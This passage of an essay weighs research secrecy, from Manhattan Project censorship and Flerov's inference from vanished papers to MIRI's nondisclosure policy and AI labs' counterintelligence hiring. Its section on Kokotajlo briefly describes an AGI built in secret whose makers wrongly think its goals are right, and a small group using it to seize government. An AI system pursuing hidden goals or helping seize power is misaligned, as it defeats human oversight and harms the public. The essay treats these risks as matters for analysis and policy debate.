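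Szilard had already persuaded colleagues to withhold two important results: Louis Turner's prediction of the element later named plutonium, and Fermi's measurement showing that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which made graphite suitable for a reactor. Weart dates this to the spring of 1940, some months earlier than Aschenbrenner does. German physicists later mismeasured carbon's neutron absorption, had no American figure to correct them, and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. Plokhy instead attributes the choice to a lack of access to pure graphite by Werner Heisenberg, the key figure in the German project. If so, Fermi's number would have helped the Germans less than Weart and Aschenbrenner suppose, though they would still have learned from it that pure graphite was worth getting.

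The halt on publication probably did some good against Germany, whose physicists relied on what others published. It did not protect the work from the Soviet Union, whose spies in Britain and the Manhattan Project may have saved its bomb programme about two years.

### The lieutenant who noticed the missing papers

The halt in publication also alerted Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. He served as an air force lieutenant during the war but still looked for foreign research on uranium whenever he could. He noticed that the articles had stopped and concluded that other countries had made the subject secret because they were building a bomb.

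Flerov wrote to physicists and officials, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin. In that letter, according to Pais's *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (1990), he complained that the government's representative for science was ignoring him. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* quotes his warning that once the West had a bomb there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work.

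Flerov was right about the bomb, but it is doubtful that his letter changed much. The order of events suggests why.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1940 | A *New York Times* article on uranium prompts Soviet scientists to seek a research programme |
| June 1940 | American physicists begin to censor their papers on fission |
| June 1941 | Germany invades the Soviet Union, and Soviet physicists turn to other war work |
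| September 1941 | A Soviet spy in London confirms that Britain has decided to build a bomb |
| April 1942 | Flerov writes to Stalin |
| September 1942 | Stalin approves a resolution to resume research on uranium |

The spy's report came seven months before the letter, according to the dates in a Carnegie Corporation of New York summary (1995) of David Holloway's history. According to a review of the same history in *The New York Review of Books*, Soviet intelligence also had a British committee's report that a bomb was feasible, almost certainly from the spy John Cairncross. The reviewer thought it unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference. In *Bomb Geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg also trace the Kremlin's new interest in its nuclear scientists to secret intelligence.

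The best evidence that the letters mattered comes from Sergei Kaftanov, the science representative Flerov had complained about. According to the biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, Kaftanov recalled them as one of the essential factors in the decision to start a weapons programme. But the museum says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter addressed to him. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb, said only that it might have played some role.

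Readers could also learn about atomic research and the secrecy around it from the press, without having to deduce it from missing papers. Plokhy traces the first official Soviet uranium effort to a front-page *New York Times* article of May 1940, published before Breit's committee existed. A historian at Yale clipped it and sent it to his father, Vladimir Vernadsky, a prominent Soviet scientist, and by the end of July the Soviet Academy of Sciences had a uranium commission. The article also reported that scientists were reluctant to talk about the discovery. During the war, *TIME* reported that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship", that atom-smashing research at the University of California was now secret, and that the *Physical Review* was coming out half as often.

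### What an institute gives away by announcing a policy

MIRI's 2018 nondisclosure policy was public too, but an intelligence analyst reading the announcement would not have learned whether MIRI had found anything.

A rough calculation shows how this differs from what Flerov noticed. Suppose that in 1942 a Soviet physicist gave a 10% chance that foreign scientists were building a bomb. If they were, there was a 90% chance that their papers on fission would disappear. If not, there was a 5% chance. Once the papers had disappeared, the physicist should have put the chance of a bomb project at

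(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 67%

If an institute withholds its research by default, its silence shouldn't change an analyst's estimate of whether it has made a breakthrough, because it would be just as silent after a wasted year. But if it published everything except its work on one topic, a reader could tell which topic it considered important.

MIRI adopted its policy partly to save time, so the policy is weaker evidence than the analyst might think that MIRI expected to find something. Flerov had far stronger grounds for his conclusion. He was a specialist who knew what the missing papers should have been about, and scientists in several countries had stopped publishing on a subject already known to be promising. A specialist at a spy agency might draw a similar conclusion if several well-known alignment theorists stopped publishing on the same question in the same month,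 but if one obscure theorist stopped, most people would assume that he or she had taken a job elsewhere.

Explaining why something is secret can be riskier than keeping quiet. In computer security, a company may tell customers to block certain traffic until they have installed a fix, without saying what the flaw is. The participant with a career in secrecy said this works for a couple of weeks at best, because the warning shows people where to look. In another discussion, a commenter gave the example of al-Qaeda, which began to explore biological weapons after learning that the United States was worried about them. A theorist who publicly describes which part of a theory is too dangerous to publish may be more likely to attract spies than one who publishes nothing and gives no reason.

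### Secrets between colleagues

Compartmentalisation means giving each insider only the secrets their work requires. MIRI went quite far in this direction. A former researcher said it had a rule against asking colleagues about their projects, because somebody on a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Researchers were supposed to tell an executive what they were doing, and the executive could put people with similar projects in touch.

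The reader who called this "nuts" did not object to keeping ideas about AGI off the internet. But the reader argued that people at MIRI presumably understood the danger already, and that to stay ahead of everyone else they needed to be able to think together without asking permission. The reader thought routing information through one authority made sense for governments and corporations, which have to manage employees who may not share their aims.

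Someone else defended the rule as standard practice in military and intelligence organisations. They limit what even trusted people know, so that any one mistake exposes less. Good people occasionally make mistakes, and the effort needed to prevent them rises very fast as the risk approaches zero. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 2% chance of letting it out each year. If twenty people know it, the chance that at least one of them lets it out in a year is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. If three people know it, the chance is about 6%.

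The reader accepted the explanation and admitted they had not thought much about how to design an organisation. Another participant still leaned towards openness inside MIRI, though perhaps with less access for people the researchers had less reason to trust.

The military comparison is weakest for theoretical research. Engineers can design an aircraft's radar without seeing drawings of its engine, but a theorist often can't tell in advance whose half-finished proof contains the step they need. Compartments also do little to stop a hacker if all the files are on one poorly protected server.

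Secrecy measures suit AI companies better than small institutes. Aschenbrenner thinks that probably only dozens of people at a company need to know how to implement a given breakthrough, even if more of them know the general idea. He points to trading firms that stay profitable although an employee could give away their advantage in an hour's conversation. He would accept a 10% slowdown in research in exchange for security, because a country that advances somewhat more slowly but keeps its lead is better off than one whose rivals steal everything. This only helps if the security works, and a small institute could slow its research by 10% and still have its secrets stolen.

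### What secrecy costs the people who keep it

Szilard saw in 1940 that secrecy would be hardest on young physicists, who needed to publish to build a reputation, and he suggested paying them extra if they held papers back. Breit promised that the withheld papers would eventually be published with their original dates. A young theorist who joins a secretive institute today also gives up publications, but without knowing whether the secrecy will ever end.

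Secrecy also makes ordinary conversation harder. One member of the AI safety community described often spending 5 to 25 minutes at the start of a meeting discussing what each person could repeat, and regularly declining information that came with strict conditions. The same person recalled a researcher who sat down to discuss secrecy and realised ten minutes later that secrecy kept them from explaining their own views.

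Secrecy can also harm the people doing the work. Somebody who had done classified work at an American company had the strong impression that employees who reported money or mental-health problems risked losing their security clearance, and sometimes their jobs. That gives employees a reason to hide these problems, which a foreign spy could exploit. In the discussion of MIRI, another participant thought it was a particularly bad idea for people doing distressing work to have only a superior to confide in.

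The participant with a career in secrecy went further and said that people who worry about AI risk have a "profoundly unrealistic, sometimes outright romanticized" view of secrecy. This critic thought MIRI's policy would hurt its friends more than its adversaries. Allies would get ideas late, through rumours, while everyone worried about what they were allowed to say. But if a secret reached one person in a large hostile organisation, it would soon spread to everyone there who could use it, and the organisation would keep its own improvements to itself. The critic also thought secrecy would throw away the AI safety community's main advantage, its ability to take up new ideas and change course quickly. MIRI would also lose donors and recruits, since few people want to support research they can't see, and would find it harder to persuade anyone to heed its warnings.

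Someone replied that Apple keeps secrets and does well. The critic answered that Apple's secrets need to last only two or three years. The critic added that a Google engineer who stole one could be fired or prosecuted for showing it to the wrong colleague, while a government that stole an idea for AGI from MIRI would have nothing to fear from MIRI.

The critic was anonymous, named no AI safety secret that had leaked, and wasn't sure how much MIRI was trying to keep secrets and how much it was just saving time. The argument is strong about states, because RAND's much more detailed assessments also suggest that a small organisation can't keep them out. It is less convincing about other AI researchers, who mostly don't steal and so would find an unpublished idea harder to get.

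The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued in 1989 that secrecy works well for governments in a short emergency, when people still have the habits they learned in open science. Over the years, he thought, insiders increasingly settle technical disputes by political strength because outsiders can't point out mistakes. One sceptic replied that the NSA and many defence contractors have worked in secret for decades without obviously getting worse, but agreed that secrecy makes errors harder to catch.

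### Turnstiles and former spies

AI companies have begun to adopt some of the intelligence world's methods and hire its people. Ma (2026) reports in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* that Anthropic recruited 33 employees for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. According to the headline, former spies are paid $500,000.

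Constantin summarises a *Financial Times* investigation of what these companies do:

- **OpenAI** has hired from the CIA, and an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years runs its corporate security. It closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps its private meeting rooms apart from those that visitors can use.
- **Anthropic** has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. It says it vets employees strictly and limits what they can access. A former deputy director of the CIA sits on its national security advisory council.
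- **Meta** keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Many of these measures are aimed at insiders, which makes sense after a recording device was found in an OpenAI conference room. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers want AI companies to control employees' access to sensitive information even more tightly. But locked buildings and vetting don't stop hackers working from abroad, and security reviews reported in December still found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state attackers.

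A lone theorist can adopt almost none of these security measures. Someone working at home can't vet friends or control access as an institution does, and trying to would probably leave fewer friends to discuss the theory with.

### Hidden from Congress but not from Moscow

If companies become good at keeping secrets, they may also keep them from people who ought to know. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that a company that builds AGI will by default hide it for some months. He guessed that companies already took about three to nine months to announce a new capability, and he expects them to wait longer for AGI because they will fear a public backlash and faster competition.

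During that time, perhaps a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the system was safe. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously, and would hesitate to consult outsiders for fear of leaks. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is an AGI whose makers wrongly believe it has the right goals. If the makers did get the goals right, those few people would control a system that could help them take over the government.

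Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared Congress would cut off its funding. They failed to hide it from the Soviet Union, and he says Stalin knew more about it than Congress did. He expects the Chinese government to find out about a secret AGI project in the same way, even if the American public doesn't.

Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make a dangerous race worse. He now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever a company announces. He wants companies to report what their best internal systems can do, publish their reasons for thinking those systems safe, and let at least ten thousand outside researchers study the models under close monitoring. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking for mistakes. He doesn't want companies to publish everything,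 and would still keep model weights from terrorists.

One reason for caution is that an announcement can set off a race. When Joliot's group published its work on fission in April 1939, it helped to start official research in Britain and Germany. That is less likely to happen with AI now, because governments already know that companies are trying to build AGI, but news that one had succeeded might still persuade a hesitant government to spend much more. Kokotajlo's worries about safety and power apply whether or not spies learn anything, because a small group working in secret could still make a fatal mistake.

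His proposal separates information about what a system can do from information about how to build it. This works fairly well for test results but less well for a general theory of agents, because outsiders may be unable to check a proof that an AGI is safe without learning a good deal about how the AGI thinks.

### Which secrets are worth protecting, and from whom

A lone theorist has most reason to hide the rare result that would improve AI systems on the first try, as Wentworth advised. Not publishing it works reasonably well, because the theorist is hiding it from AI companies and other researchers. Definitions and half-finished proofs are worth sharing, because the theorist needs other people to find the mistakes in them. Ordinary account security is worthwhile against opportunistic thieves, but even giving up every collaborator would not stop a determined state. Any confidential information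 shared by friends at AI companies probably deserves more protection than the theorist's own notes.

A small institute can protect a few results much better than it can protect everything. Its most valuable secret may be its own opinion of which ideas work. A spy who copied a decade of research would have to search through many failures to find the useful pages, and a short list of the promising ideas would save most of that work. The institute can reasonably hope to keep such a list from rival researchers and ordinary criminals. If it believed that a result could lead to AGI within a year or two, it would also have to worry about states, which it could not keep out by itself. It would then need help from a government or a large company, and would probably have to reveal at least part of the secret to get it.

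A large company has weights and training methods that states already want. It has money to defend them, but it can't keep them from the strongest states without government help. It has much less reason to hide how capable its systems are or what its safety tests have found. Foreign spies may learn those things anyway, and keeping them from the public mainly prevents outsiders from noticing the company's mistakes.
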